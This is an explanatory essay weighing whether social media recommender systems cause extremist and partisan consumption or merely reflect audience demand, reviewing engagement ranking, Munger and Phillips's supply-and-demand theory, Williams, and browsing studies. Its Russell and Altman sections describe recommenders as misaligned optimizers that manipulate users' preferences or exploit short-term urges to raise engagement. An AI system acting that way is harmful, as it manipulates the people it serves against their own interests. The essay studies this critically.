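# Do Recommender Systems Cause Harm or Reflect Demand? The Demand-Side Critique and Its Limits

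## The accusation against recommenders and the demand-side reply

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items each user of a website or app sees. Recommenders fill the feeds on Facebook and Instagram, the sidebar on YouTube and the For You page on TikTok. Netflix and Amazon use them to suggest films and products. Journalists, politicians and many researchers accuse the social media versions of steering people towards partisan, hateful and extreme material. Some people who work on artificial intelligence go further and call these systems an early example of AI pursuing the wrong goal on a huge scale.

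In reply to both charges, defenders of the demand-side critique hold that audiences want this material, look for it themselves, and would find it without an algorithm's help. Demand here means what people would choose to consume from the options open to them. The dispute is therefore largely about how much recommenders, rather than viewers' own preferences, determine what people watch.

### How a feed ranks posts

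A feed can work without a recommender. Until 2016, Twitter mostly used a chronological feed, which showed users posts and reposts from the accounts they followed, newest first. Twitter then began to rank posts using predictions, and TikTok built a feed in which the accounts a user follows hardly matter.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, explains why almost every platform came to rank posts by engagement, meaning whether users click, watch, like, share or reply. A company wants advertising revenue and users who come back, but nobody can measure how showing one post to one person affects either, so a platform cannot use them to choose the next post. It can, however, record engagement with every post within moments.

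Engagement-based ranking puts items in order of the engagement that a model expects them to produce. The software first collects candidate posts, which on Facebook have come mostly from friends and followed pages. For each candidate, a statistical model trained on past behaviour estimates how likely this user is to like it, share it, comment on it and so on. The software multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen, adds up the results, and sorts the posts by the total. In symbols, the score of item *i* for user *u* is

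score(*u*, *i*) = Σₐ *w*ₐ · P(*a* | *u*, *i*)

where *a* runs over the actions that the platform counts and *w*ₐ is the weight on each. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a like has weight 1 and a comment weight 5. A holiday photo with a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a comment scores 0.25. A post about immigration with an 8% chance of a like and a 6% chance of a comment scores 0.38 and goes on top, though the user is less likely to like it.

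Platforms differ in what they count. In the early 2020s, Facebook combined likes, reactions, reshares and comments into a measure called Meaningful Social Interactions, while YouTube ranked videos by expected watch time, counting an ignored video as zero minutes and one abandoned after a minute as one. Before 2012, YouTube had ranked by clicks, and misleading thumbnails spread across the site until the company changed the measure.

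That episode is a small example of trouble with a proxy objective, a measurable target that stands in for what matters. Developers know that engagement is a proxy, and they combine it with other rules, including some that demote posts they judge harmful. The engagement formula may be a small part of the code, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, but it is still the core of the system. Ranking also matters on feeds that contain only accounts the user follows, because people rarely reach the end. Instagram reported that its users saw just 30% of the posts in their feeds in 2016.

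### The accusation in two forms

The more familiar accusation is about extremism. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote in the *New York Times* in March 2018 that YouTube may be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024), in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, reconstruct the reasoning behind such charges: recommenders optimize for engagement, and inflammatory and like-minded posts get more engagement than the average post, so recommenders show people more of them. In the "rabbit hole" version, each recommendation is also a little more extreme than the last, so that someone who starts with campaign speeches ends up watching white supremacists.

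The argument seems plausible, and the immigration post above shows how the arithmetic could work. But amplification means more exposure or consumption than under some stated baseline, such as a chronological feed, and popular versions of the argument often leave the baseline out.

The other form comes from people worried about AI in general. They see recommenders as misaligned optimizers, meaning systems that effectively pursue an objective different from what the people they affect would want. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, made the best-known version of this argument in 2019, in a *Wired* article with Olaf Groth and Mark Nitzberg and in the book *Human Compatible*. In the book, Russell claims that software can get more clicks by acting to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable" than by finding out what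 people like and serving it.

In a World Economic Forum podcast interview from around the time of his 2021 Reith Lectures, Russell explained the mechanism. The software represents a person only as a click history, perhaps the last hundred or thousand items and whether the person clicked on each. A learned rule, or policy, uses that history to choose the next item, and training adjusts the policy to increase the long-term click rate. The policy can therefore increase that rate by showing a sequence of items that changes what the person will click on later.

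A hypothetical example shows why the long term matters here. Suppose a user clicks on 30% of the items that suit her present tastes. Over 100 items, a policy that only serves those tastes gets 30 clicks. Now suppose another policy starts with ten strident political items. She clicks on only two of them, but seeing all ten narrows her tastes, so she clicks on 40% of the next ninety. The total is 2 + 36 = 38 clicks. A system that optimized only for the next click would never show those ten items, because she is less likely to click on them than on items that suit her present tastes. Russell connects this to politics with a separate claim, that people with more extreme views tend to click more predictably.

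Russell has made these claims with varying confidence. *Human Compatible* lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences, and potentially the end of the European Union and NATO. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell (2021) writes only that the effect "may be contributing" to polarization and extremism, and he uses it to illustrate a general thesis that machines pursuing fixed objectives will go wrong because people can seldom write their objectives down completely. In the World Economic Forum interview, he described the evidence as suggestive and inconclusive, since the companies keep the records that would settle the matter. He also thought the companies had not intended the effect. His confidence rested on mathematical models, and CITRIS, a University of California research institute, describes a study of such preference shifts by a Berkeley team that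 included him. Whether deployed recommenders work this way is disputed.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a related point in a social media post, calling algorithmic feeds "the first at-scale misaligned AIs". Altman (2025) gives a fuller version in the June essay *The Gentle Singularity*, writing that the algorithms behind feeds clearly understand a user's short-term preferences, and keep people scrolling by "exploiting something in your brain that overrides your long-term preference". *Social media feeds misaligned when viewed through AI safety*, a late-2025 post on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar charge, citing a September 2025 study in which researchers at Michigan, Stanford and MIT found the feed of X (formerly Twitter) misaligned with its users' values.

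Russell's and Altman's remarks describe different faults, though people often treat them as the same. Russell says the software changes what people want. Altman says the feed finds a want that a person already has and serves it at the expense of another want that the person cares about more. Proof that viewers of extreme videos had wanted them all along would count against Russell's claim but be largely compatible with Altman's.

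### The demand-side reply

The reply contains three claims, each more ambitious than the one before:

1. Most consumption of extreme material comes from people who already wanted it.
2. Without the recommender, these people would consume as much of it or more.
3. The recommender is therefore a mirror, and the fault lies with the audience.

These can be called the prior-demand claim, the counterfactual claim and the mirror claim. The first two are empirical, and viewing records, surveys and experiments can help test them. One can be true while the other is false. If a man who already liked extreme videos went from watching ten a week to forty once a recommender began queuing them for him, the prior-demand claim would be true of him and the counterfactual claim would be false.

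The mirror claim is different because it is partly about blame. Viewing data alone cannot establish who is at fault. That also requires a value premise, such as that it is not wrong to give people what they want and would have got elsewhere anyway. Some people believe this, but it is hardly obvious. A bartender who keeps serving a drunk regular can truthfully say that the man came in thirsty and would otherwise have gone to the bar next door, but many people, and some legislatures, still blame the bartender.

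Political scientists and computational social scientists have made the academic case for the reply, including Kevin Munger and Joseph Phillips, who frame it in terms of supply and demand. Essayists also make it, as do platform companies, which have an obvious interest in the answer. These groups disagree on how far to take the reply, and the scholars tend not to go as far as the mirror claim.

Budak and colleagues' review in *Nature* is among the strongest statements of the demand-side reply. They conclude that audience demand matters more than algorithms in exposing people to false and extremist content, and that on average algorithms tend to push users towards more moderate material. They also accept that algorithms can have important effects, and they warn that most of their evidence comes from the United States and Western Europe. Yet they still want to hold platforms accountable for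 what happens at the extremes, where a small number of people consume a great deal of this content. They focus on the tools that let producers of harmful content reach an audience and profit from it, such as subscriptions, group membership and payments to creators.

Narayanan doubts that "the algorithm" and "users' natural behavior" are the right explanations to choose between. In his Knight First Amendment Institute essay, he argues that many of social media's problems come from users and algorithms acting on each other, so it is a mistake to blame each problem on only one of them. He compares a platform to road traffic, where a new road can slow everyone down because drivers respond to it.

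### Exposure, choice and the counterfactual

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from mixing up three quantities. Suppose that in one week a video site shows a user, Dana, 100 videos, 10 of them from an extreme channel. She watches 20 videos, 6 from the extreme channel and 14 from the other 90. Her exposure is what the site shows her, and 10% of it is extreme. Her choice is which of those videos she watches. She watches 60% of the extreme videos and only about 16% of the rest, which looks like demand.

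The counterfactual is what Dana would have seen or done had the recommender been different or absent. Suppose she has subscribed to the channel for years, and a chronological feed would have shown her every upload, leading her to watch nine videos instead of six. Then the recommender reduced her extreme viewing by three videos. Or suppose a recommendation introduced her to the channel last month, and she would otherwise never have heard of it. Then the recommender caused all six views, along with any taste for the channel she has since acquired. The site's log for the week is identical in both cases.

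An exposure figure can sound large or tiny depending on what it is compared with. Facebook reported that posts by Russian trolls reached as many as 126 million Americans before the 2016 election, and the press repeated the number widely. Budak and colleagues point out that those posts made up an estimated 0.004% of what Americans saw in the news feed. Public engagement is also a poor guide to what people read in private. Among links that Facebook users had shared publicly at least 100 times, 7.0% of clicks went to fake news sites, nearly three times the 2.5% in representative data.

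Nobody knows whether France's yellow vest protests would have been smaller without Facebook. One press report called them "a beast born entirely from Facebook", and the protesters did organize there, but France also has a history of street protest going back to the Revolution.

The same slippage affects arguments for the demand-side reply. In the second half of 2020, 6.3% of YouTube users accounted for 79.8% of exposure to extremist channels. Defenders of the reply cite such figures, and the concentration counts against the idea that YouTube was radicalizing the average viewer. But it doesn't alone establish prior demand, since a recommender that drew a few susceptible people in deeply would produce the same pattern. Viewers of these channels were also more likely to have expressed hostile sexism and racial resentment beforehand, which is better evidence of prior demand but doesn't show how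 much they would have watched without recommendations.

Evidence on the counterfactual has to come from a change in what is available to people. Parler, a social media site popular with the far right, went offline after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Overall consumption of fringe content did not measurably fall, because users moved to similar sites. Budak and colleagues cite this as evidence that people who want such content will find it elsewhere, and it does support that view. But the shutdown removed an entire site, including its followed accounts and its community, while close substitutes stayed open. It does not show what would happen if YouTube kept its videos and dropped its recommendations.

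The question is also hard to answer, because recommenders are trained on users' past choices and then influence their next ones. Budak and colleagues acknowledge that this feedback loop limits how well anyone can separate demand from algorithmic influence. Narayanan concludes in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that researchers are not close to being able to observe and explain these loops in full, partly because their methods are immature and partly because platforms give them too little access.

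## The supply-and-demand account of online media

In 2019, Kevin Munger and Joseph Phillips, then political scientists at Penn State, circulated a working paper called *A Supply and Demand Framework for YouTube Politics*. They argued that YouTube had made political video cheap to produce and easy to find, so people with unusual tastes could finally watch something that suited them. Munger and Phillips (2022) published a much-revised version in a journal as *Right-Wing YouTube*. They use "supply" to mean the videos that people make and the costs and rewards of making them.

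### The "zombie bite" theory

Munger and Phillips argued against the rabbit-hole story, in which YouTube's algorithm leads people to far-right videos that convert them. They nicknamed it the "zombie bite" theory, a dig at an August 2019 study by the computer scientist Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, who described people as "infected" once they had commented on videos from the Alt-Right, the openly white nationalist part of the online right.

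Reason's *Study: YouTube's Fringe Video Viewers Aren't Passive Zombies* quotes long passages from the working paper, in which Munger and Phillips compare the zombie bite theory to the "hypodermic needle" model of the 1930s and 1940s. That model held that mass media inject opinions into a passive public, and they say researchers have repeatedly discredited it. They also point out that the August study's own results gave the zombie bite theory little support. A simulated viewer that started with a video from the Alt-Lite, a somewhat milder group than the Alt-Right, and followed five recommendations at random reached an Alt-Right video on about one trip in 1,700. Starting from mainstream news, it reached one on no more than one trip in 10,000.

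Munger and Phillips thought the theory had caught on because it "implies an obvious policy solution". Under the theory, if Google, which owns YouTube, accepted lower profits and changed the algorithm, alternative media would shrink, and journalists and academics would be the gatekeepers of knowledge again. The pair called this wishful thinking. In *Susan Wojcicki Wants You To Think That YouTube's Algorithm is All-Powerful*, Munger admits that reviewers doubted the algorithmic view was as widespread as he and Phillips believed. In the milder journal version, the two call the "radicalization pipeline" a narrative rather than a theory and attribute its popularity to press coverage.

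The charge may well be fair, but it is about motives, and a theory can be true even if it is convenient for the people who hold it. The demand-side reply is itself convenient for YouTube. Munger's partial answer is that YouTube's managers seem to like the algorithm story too. When a *New York Times* journalist suggested that staff "tinker" with the system, Susan Wojcicki, then YouTube's chief executive, interrupted to say that she hoped they did more than tinker. Munger wonders why critics of technology companies would want to repeat the companies' own claims about how powerful their products are.

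### Cheap video and paying fans

The supply side of the theory starts with how little labor online video requires. Television needs camera operators, editors and producers, but one person with a laptop can run a political channel on YouTube. Munger and Phillips estimate that an hour of live video can take only an hour to produce, while an hour's worth of written posts can take days or weeks. Debates between hosts fill the time especially efficiently and are dramatic enough to keep people watching.

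YouTube pays creators a share of advertising revenue, but it has increasingly withheld advertising from political videos. This cut the far right's income and pushed creators to raise money from their fans. Viewers of a live stream can buy "super chats", messages that the host reads aloud, and many channels also take monthly donations through sites such as Patreon. Jordan Peterson was making more than $33,000 a month on Patreon before he deleted his account. Unlike advertising, which rewards a large audience, donations can support a channel whose audience is small but devoted, so even a political position that few people hold can have a full-time broadcaster.

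A new channel also needs viewers to find it, and in the theory the recommender helps them do so. Creators choose titles and tags that help YouTube's software suggest their videos, so an unknown vlogger can appear beside a television network. Munger and Phillips say that YouTube automates the matching of tastes to content.

Cheap entry has not spread the audience evenly, however. Munger et al. (2025) found that a small number of channels dominate political YouTube.

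### An audience that was already there

Somebody has to choose to watch a video, however cheap it is, and Munger and Phillips argue that viewers leave when a title has deceived or bored them. They think it is premature to discuss how far-right videos radicalize people before considering how an audience for those videos "could have already existed" without media close to its ideal points. An ideal point is the position on a political scale that a person would most like their media to take.

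They give several reasons to expect such an audience. Unemployment has long drawn people, especially men, to the far right, and the United States has been losing manufacturing jobs for decades. Social isolation and a sense of political powerlessness are also risk factors for extremism. Many of the people affected have time to fill, and video suits them better than text because they can follow it while driving or wearing headphones at work. By January 2018, 60% of YouTube viewing was on mobile devices.

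Isolated viewers may also form parasocial relationships with hosts. The term, from a 1956 article about broadcasting by Donald Horton and Richard Wohl, refers to a one-sided bond with a performer. The bond feels less one-sided when a YouTube host reads out a viewer's message. Fans also meet each other in comment sections and chat groups. Committed viewers and creators reinforce each other's radical beliefs in these communities, which Munger and Phillips consider a greater threat than the algorithm.

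Attachment to a host fits poorly with the rest of the theory because it grows out of the viewing, whereas unemployment comes before it. The attachment is therefore at least partly an endogenous preference, a taste that the system serving it helps to produce. Munger and Phillips acknowledge that it is difficult to separate the effect of viewers' circumstances from the persuasive effect of the videos.

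Caleb, the central figure of the *New York Times* podcast *Rabbit Hole*, became far-right after YouTube recommended him a video by the far-right creator Stefan Molyneux and he watched many more. Munger asks how different the algorithm would have needed to be to prevent this. Molyneux was popular, so Caleb would probably have come across him anyway, and after one video he could simply have watched the rest. This seems a reasonable point about the algorithm.

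But Munger also says that Caleb started out lonely and alienated, not as a xenophobe waiting for someone to agree with him. He liked an irreverent internet style that, from about 2013 to 2017, many far-right creators but hardly any left-wing ones used in their political videos. Later, left-wing creators with a similar style helped talk him out of his views. Munger writes that "the demand is already there", and Caleb certainly wanted something, but it doesn't seem to have been far-right politics until he had watched a good deal of it.

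### Precedents in newspapers and cable television

Economists studied how audiences shape the news well before YouTube became influential. In *What Drives Media Slant?*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010) examined 433 American daily newspapers to find out whether readers or owners better explained the papers' political slant. They measured slant by comparing each paper's wording with speeches in Congress. In 2005, for example, Republicans in Congress said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times.

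In their model, the value that a household gets from reading a newspaper is

*u* = *ū* − γ(*y* − *y*\*)² + ε

where *y* is the paper's slant, *y*\* is the slant that people in that area prefer, and γ is how much a mismatch bothers them. The term *ū* covers the paper's appeal apart from its slant, and ε covers the household's own quirks. Because the model squares the mismatch, a paper four steps from a reader's ideal is 16 times as off-putting as a paper one step away.

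Readers' politics explained about 20% of the variation in slant. Owners explained about 4%, which was not statistically significant. Gentzkow and Shapiro estimate that about 63% of the variation is probably noise in their measure. If so, readers' politics explains more than half of the rest.

Newspapers' slant might match their readers' politics because conservative papers made their readers conservative. To check, Gentzkow and Shapiro used church attendance, which predicts people's politics and which a local paper is unlikely to affect, and the link between readers' politics and slant remained. They do not conclude that newspapers have no effect on beliefs, and evidence that news changes political behaviour was part of their reason for doing the study.

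The finding supports the idea that media companies follow their audiences, but a recommender has opportunities for influence that a newspaper editor in 2005 lacked. A newspaper sells much the same edition to a whole city, while a recommender chooses separately for each person and learns from the response.

Munger and Phillips draw more directly on research about cable television. Markus Prior, in *Post-Broadcast Democracy* (2007), and Kevin Arceneaux and Martin Johnson, in a 2013 book on partisan news, studied what happened when viewers went from a few channels to dozens. Given more choice, many people stopped watching the news. Arceneaux and Johnson built an "active audience" theory on such choices, arguing that scholars had paid too much attention to what broadcasters supply and too little to what viewers pick.

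### Ten viewers and three channels

An invented example shows how extreme viewing can rise without anyone becoming more extreme. Ten viewers have ideal points from 1, on the far left, to 10, on the far right. There are two channels, at 4 and 6, and everyone watches the nearer one. Viewer 5 is halfway between the channels and picks channel 4.

Then someone starts a channel at 9. Viewer 8 is two steps from channel 6 but only one from the new channel, so she moves. Viewers 9 and 10 move as well. Viewer 7 is still closer to channel 6 and stays.

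| | Channel 4 | Channel 6 | Channel 9 | Average position watched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 5 viewers | 5 viewers | none | 5.0 |
| After | 5 viewers | 2 viewers | 3 viewers | 5.9 |

Extreme viewing has gone from nothing to 30% of the total, though nobody's opinion has changed.

Suppose instead that the three viewers who switched channels had all started with views at 6, happy with channel 6, and that the new channel shifted their views to 8, 9 and 10. The table would be identical. Tracking each viewer's channel choices would not help either, since in both versions the same three people leave channel 6 for channel 9. To tell sorting from persuasion, a researcher would need to know what the viewers thought before the new channel arrived.

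The example also leaves out the effort of finding a channel. Munger and Phillips include this in their explanation when they say that YouTube lowered "search costs". Suppose people will search for a new channel only if it brings them more than two steps closer to their ideal point. Viewers 9 and 10 each gain three steps, so they search. Viewer 8 gains only one step, so she doesn't, but she watches the channel if a recommender shows it to her. The prior-demand claim is true of her because her taste existed before the recommendation. The counterfactual claim is false because she would have stayed with channel 6 without the recommender.

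### Far-right viewing after 2017

For evidence, Munger and Phillips took a list of political YouTubers compiled by the communication scholar Rebecca Lewis and tracked 35 right-wing channels with about 26,000 videos. They sorted the channels into three groups. The Conservatives, such as Ben Shapiro, avoid explicit racism. The Alt-Lite enjoys offending progressives and talks about race more openly. The Alt-Right is white nationalist and antisemitic.

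Views for the Conservatives, the Alt-Lite and the Alt-Right all grew between 2013 and 2016. From the middle of 2017, views for the Alt-Lite and the Alt-Right fell steeply, even though these channels were uploading more, while views for the Conservatives kept growing or levelled off. YouTube began demoting far-right content only in January 2019, so the demotion cannot have caused the fall.

Munger and Phillips suggest that many viewers watched far-right videos because nothing else on YouTube was closer to their views, and that they left when mainstream conservatives arrived. In the example above, a new channel at 7.5 would take viewer 8 away from channel 9. If far-right videos reliably converted their viewers, fewer should have left when a milder option appeared. Munger and Phillips offer this explanation only as a hypothesis that fits the trends.

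"Right-Wing YouTube: A Supply and Demand Perspective" has some serious problems. It describes the algorithm as "something of a black box" and accepts that YouTube may have changed it before 2019 in ways that hurt the far right. The view counts are running totals that don't show when each view happened. When the numbers were collected again in May 2020, old Conservative videos had gained so many views, about a billion for Steven Crowder alone, that the earlier pattern was hard to see. By then, 10% of the Alt-Right videos had disappeared, compared with 1% of the Conservative ones.

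According to a *Wired* report that Reason quotes, Lewis objected that some far-right creators on the list had lost popularity and been replaced by newer ones whom Munger and Phillips left out. The objection is a good one because creators on any fixed list tend to lose popularity over time. That general tendency doesn't explain why Conservatives on the same list held up, but a shift to newer far-right channels would.

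A smaller audience may also be more committed. The Alt-Lite and Alt-Right channels drew many comments per view even as their total views fell. Munger and Phillips conclude that their figures "still allow for a large role of the recommendation system", and that far-right videos may well radicalize some of their keenest viewers. Munger also thinks the algorithm matters much more on TikTok, so a theory that fitted YouTube in 2016 may not apply to all later platforms.

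### Horta Ribeiro's reply

Horta Ribeiro, whose August study had inspired the zombie nickname, replied in October 2019 with a generous blog post, *Comments on "A Supply and Demand Framework for YouTube Politics"*. Horta Ribeiro agreed that the zombie bite is too simple and complained that the press kept describing the study as being about the algorithm. The study's main finding was that many people who commented on Alt-Right videos had migrated from milder channels, where they had commented earlier.

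The reply's main objection is that supply and demand cannot explain this migration. Horta Ribeiro doubts that a hidden crowd of white supremacists had suddenly found the videos they wanted, and thinks it more likely that extremists had found a place to draw in new people.

As it stands, the objection proves less than he thinks, because viewers 8, 9 and 10 also move from a milder channel to an extreme one without changing their opinions. Evidence about timing could strengthen it. If people watched mild channels for years while extreme ones were a click away, and only then moved, new supply would not explain the move. A defender of the ideal-point account would have to say that these people hadn't known about the extreme channels, in which case the recommender could have introduced them.

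Horta Ribeiro's criticisms of the viewing data are more damaging. YouTube had banned the Alt-Right channels that ranked first, third and fifth by views, and some of the content had moved to other sites such as BitChute. A fall in views on YouTube might reflect these bans and departures rather than fading demand. A ban removes a channel's whole history from the data, so it would not by itself create a decline starting in 2017. It could create one if the banned channels had been growing while the others shrank.

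He also rejects how Munger and Phillips used his random walks. His team had looked at recommendations without personalization during a couple of months of 2019, when YouTube was reportedly already trying to keep such content from surfacing. In his view, the low numbers meant that the study had failed to find evidence for the zombie bite, but they did not show that the algorithm had no effect. He answered "I don't know" when it came to how much of the growth in fringe content was due to the politics of the time, to YouTube's openness to niche creators or to the algorithm.

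### Williams on gatekeepers

In *Is Social Media Destroying Democracy?* (2025), the philosopher Dan Williams extends the demand-side argument from YouTube's far right to social media and populism in general. He argues that for most of history a small elite decided what the mass media carried, so opinions the elite disliked rarely appeared, however many people held them. Once social media removed these gatekeepers, he says, voters and politicians discovered that right-wing populist views were much more common than they had realized, and people began to express them more openly.

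Williams's best evidence that the demand existed is a gap between politicians and the public. He cites research by Laurenz Guenther, who found that on cultural issues such as immigration and crime, the average European voter is as far from the average member of parliament as conservative members are from socialist ones. In the ten-viewer example, this corresponds to the old media keeping their channels at 4 and 6 while a large share of the public sat at 7 or 8. Munger and Phillips describe a different situation, in which a small audience finds white nationalist videos. Evidence that conservative views on immigration were always popular does little to show that white nationalism had a ready audience.

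The discovery step in the argument also means that social media does more than reflect opinion. It changes a man's behaviour if he starts voicing a hostile opinion he already held because his feed shows him thousands of people who share it. The ranking of posts partly determines how common an opinion looks, so a recommender could exaggerate a real demand.

Williams accepts that algorithms "make popular content worse than it would otherwise be", but he thinks it is "pure cope" to give them most of the blame. He does not estimate their share. He compares social media with a world of newspapers and broadcasters, but the case against recommenders rests on comparing a ranked feed with an unranked one. A Facebook that had only shown posts chronologically would also have removed the gatekeepers. His argument is therefore a good reason to think that open access mattered a great deal, but it does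 not establish how much ranking added.

*Scapegoating the Algorithm*, a companion essay by Williams, notes that political polarization in the United States began rising decades before social media, and that between 1996 and 2016 it rose most among older people, who used social media least. It adds that across 12 wealthy democracies over four decades, hostility between supporters of rival parties rose most in the United States and fell in half of the countries. This evidence counts strongly against social media as the main cause of polarization.

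Another of his arguments is weaker. He asks why the damage is concentrated on the American right if the platforms are to blame, since the same algorithms serve everyone. But the same algorithm can affect audiences differently, especially if they have different videos to choose from, as in Munger's description of YouTube between 2013 and 2017.

Williams has "moderately strong" confidence that social media is not the main driver of America's problems with truth and trust, and he accepts that platforms may help radicalize some people. He also does not think popular demand makes the results acceptable. He is a liberal who fears the populist right, and he suggests that social media may threaten democracy because it gives people so much of what they want.

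## Records of what people watch, search for and click

The view counts that Munger and Phillips used don't show who watched a video or how that person got to it. Other researchers have collected this information by recruiting volunteers who let software record their browsing. According to *Ideological self-selection in online news exposure* (2024), such records are more reliable than surveys because people forget what they read online and tend to exaggerate how much news they follow. But the browsing records capture only part of what each person sees.

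### How viewers reach far-right videos

The largest of these studies, *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2021), analysed the browsing of 309,813 Americans from January 2016 to December 2019. They belonged to a panel of desktop computer users run by the ratings company Nielsen, and together they opened YouTube videos 21.4 million times. The researchers sorted 974 political channels into five categories from far left to far right and a sixth, "anti-woke", for channels that mainly oppose progressive ideas about race and identity.

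For each video, they looked at the page that the viewer had visited just before:

| Previous page | Far-right videos | Left-leaning videos |
|---|---|---|
| A site outside YouTube | 41% | 34% |
| Another YouTube video | 36% | 40% |
| YouTube's homepage | 8% | 11% |
| A YouTube channel or user page | 7% | 3% |
| A search | 6% | 10% |
| Other YouTube pages | 2% | 2% |

If YouTube's recommendations favoured the far right, more far-right viewing than left-leaning viewing should start from another video. In fact slightly less did.

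Recommendations could have caused more than the 36%, though. YouTube also fills its homepage with recommendations, and counting those would bring the total to 44%. Some viewers had several browser tabs open, so the researchers may have credited an outside site with a video that YouTube had suggested in another tab. Some of the outside sites were also social networks with their own recommenders, and someone who clicks on a far-right video in a Facebook feed hasn't necessarily gone looking for it. On the other hand, people can move from one video to the next without any recommendation, for instance through a playlist.

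Hosseinmardi and colleagues also checked whether people drifted towards the far right during long sessions. In sessions of 20 or more videos, far-right videos were spread almost evenly, with slightly more near the start. Far-right videos also made up a smaller share of long sessions than of short ones. About 80% of sessions contained only one video. These findings are strong evidence against the rabbit hole within a single session, but weaker evidence against Russell's theory, in which a person's tastes could change over months.

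The longer trends are harder to interpret. Each month, the researchers grouped people by the kind of political channel they mostly watched. The far-right group was about 0.05% of users, and it shrank slightly after a peak in late 2016. Few people joined it from other groups. In a typical month, 4% of the right-wing group moved to the far right, along with 2% of the anti-woke group and 1% of the centrists. Yet far-right videos rose from 0.17% of all YouTube watch time in 2016 to 0.30% in 2019, growing faster than news as a whole. So an audience that wasn't growing was watching more. A recommender that kept suggesting far-right videos to people who already watched them would produce this pattern, but so would better videos or a more heated political climate.

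The study's best evidence for prior demand is its data on visits to other websites. Members of the far-right group were about three times as likely as the average YouTube user to visit far-right sites outside YouTube, and members of the anti-woke group were 2.2 times as likely. But this doesn't establish where their tastes came from, since someone could discover far-right politics on YouTube and then start reading Breitbart.

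Nielsen's records also leave out every recommendation that a viewer didn't click. A person who ignored a hundred far-right suggestions looks the same in the data as a person who never received one. The records exclude phones too, although the researchers found that the share of users who visited YouTube in a given month was about twice as high on mobile as on desktop. They conclude that their evidence can't rule out the recommender as a cause but fits better with people "simply having a preference for the content they consume".

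### Subscribers and people with prior resentment

Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) recruited 1,181 American adults for *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*. The participants installed a browser extension between July and December 2020. Whenever they watched a video, the extension saved the recommendations on the page, about 18 on average, so the researchers could also see the ones people didn't follow.

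The researchers used lists from academics and anti-extremism groups to identify 290 "extremist" channels, such as former Ku Klux Klan leader David Duke's, and 322 "alternative" ones. The alternative category is broad and includes Joe Rogan's channel, which alone accounted for 22% of the time participants spent watching alternative channels.

Only 6% of participants watched any extremist video, and 15% watched any alternative one. People who subscribed to at least one extremist channel accounted for 85% of extremist views, and people who subscribed to at least one alternative channel accounted for 93% of alternative views. About half of the views of each kind followed a visit to a site outside YouTube, only slightly more than for other videos. But the sites were different, and 9% of extremist views came straight after a visit to a fringe social network such as Gab or 4chan.

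Many participants had answered survey questions about race and gender in late 2018, and hostile sexism in those answers strongly predicted what they watched nearly two years later, in 2020. In the researchers' model, an otherwise typical person with the lowest hostile sexism score would watch about five seconds of extremist videos a week, and one with the highest score would watch 51 minutes. For alternative videos, the figures are 24 seconds and more than six hours. Racial resentment also predicted viewing on its own, but not once the researchers accounted for hostile sexism, which was correlated with it. Feelings towards Jews did not predict viewing.

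This is better evidence for the prior-demand claim than anything in the Nielsen data, because the attitudes came before the viewing. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that YouTube's recommendations may have made some people more resentful before the 2018 survey. The study also covers 2020, so it can't show how the recommender behaved before the 2019 demotion, when Tufekci and others were making their accusations.

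The researchers counted a rabbit hole when a participant followed a recommendation from a milder video to an alternative or extremist one and did not subscribe to any channel of that type. Rabbit holes made up 0.01% of all video visits. 3.0% of participants had at least one, and 1.0% reached an extremist video this way.

The definition is strict enough to exclude a viewer who starts on one extremist channel and follows recommendations to a dozen others. It also seems to exclude suggestions on YouTube's homepage, because the extension saved recommendations only from pages where people watched videos.

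A less reassuring result in the paper is that people who subscribed to no extremist channel received 55% of the recommendations for extremist videos and made 51% of the clicks on those recommendations. Subscribers accounted for most extremist viewing overall, but not for most of the small part that came from recommendations. The extension could detect a subscription only when someone watched the channel, so a few of these people may have been subscribers. Still, it is not quite right that the algorithm shows extremist videos only to people who signed up for them.

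Subscriptions are ambiguous evidence of demand. A viewer might have found Stefan Molyneux through recommendations in 2017, liked his videos and subscribed. By 2020, the extension would have recorded a loyal subscriber visiting a channel he had chosen. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, a 2025 paper about experiments on YouTube, also cautions that neither the subscription data nor the browsing data rules out that recommendations first introduced viewers to these channels. Experiments on feeds have found that ranking can affect whom people follow.

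Even a complete history of the subscription would not show how much this man would have watched if YouTube had never recommended anything, so other researchers have used bots to estimate what people would have seen by following recommendations alone.

### What Google shows and what people choose

A search engine makes it easier to compare what a platform shows with what its users pick. Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022) made this comparison around the American elections of 2018 and 2020 in *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*. Volunteers installed an extension that saved their Google results, and the researchers also collected records of which results they clicked and which sites they visited overall. The final version, published in *Nature* in 2023, covered the search results of 275 people in 2018 and 418 in 2020, according to the Northeastern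 University article *New research pushes back against charge that Google search engine creates partisan 'filter bubble'* (Stening, 2023).

The researchers scored each news site by who shared it on Twitter, from −1 if only Democrats did to +1 if only Republicans did. They then compared the average strong Republican with the average strong Democrat. The 2022 version, which had slightly larger samples, gives these gaps between the two:

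| | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| News that Google showed them | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| News that they clicked on in Google | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| All the news sites that they visited | 0.206 | 0.134 |

Google showed the two groups similar news, and both chose news that was more partisan than what it showed them. Differences in age, other personal characteristics and search terms explained much of the small gap in what Google showed them. Strong Republicans also visited more unreliable news sites than independents did in both years, though there was no consistent evidence that Google showed them more of these sites.

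None of these gaps is very large on a scale that runs from −1 to +1. The biggest, 0.206, is about the distance between Salon and Jacobin, both well to the left. People lean towards their own side, but the average strong partisan doesn't get news from an entirely separate set of sources.

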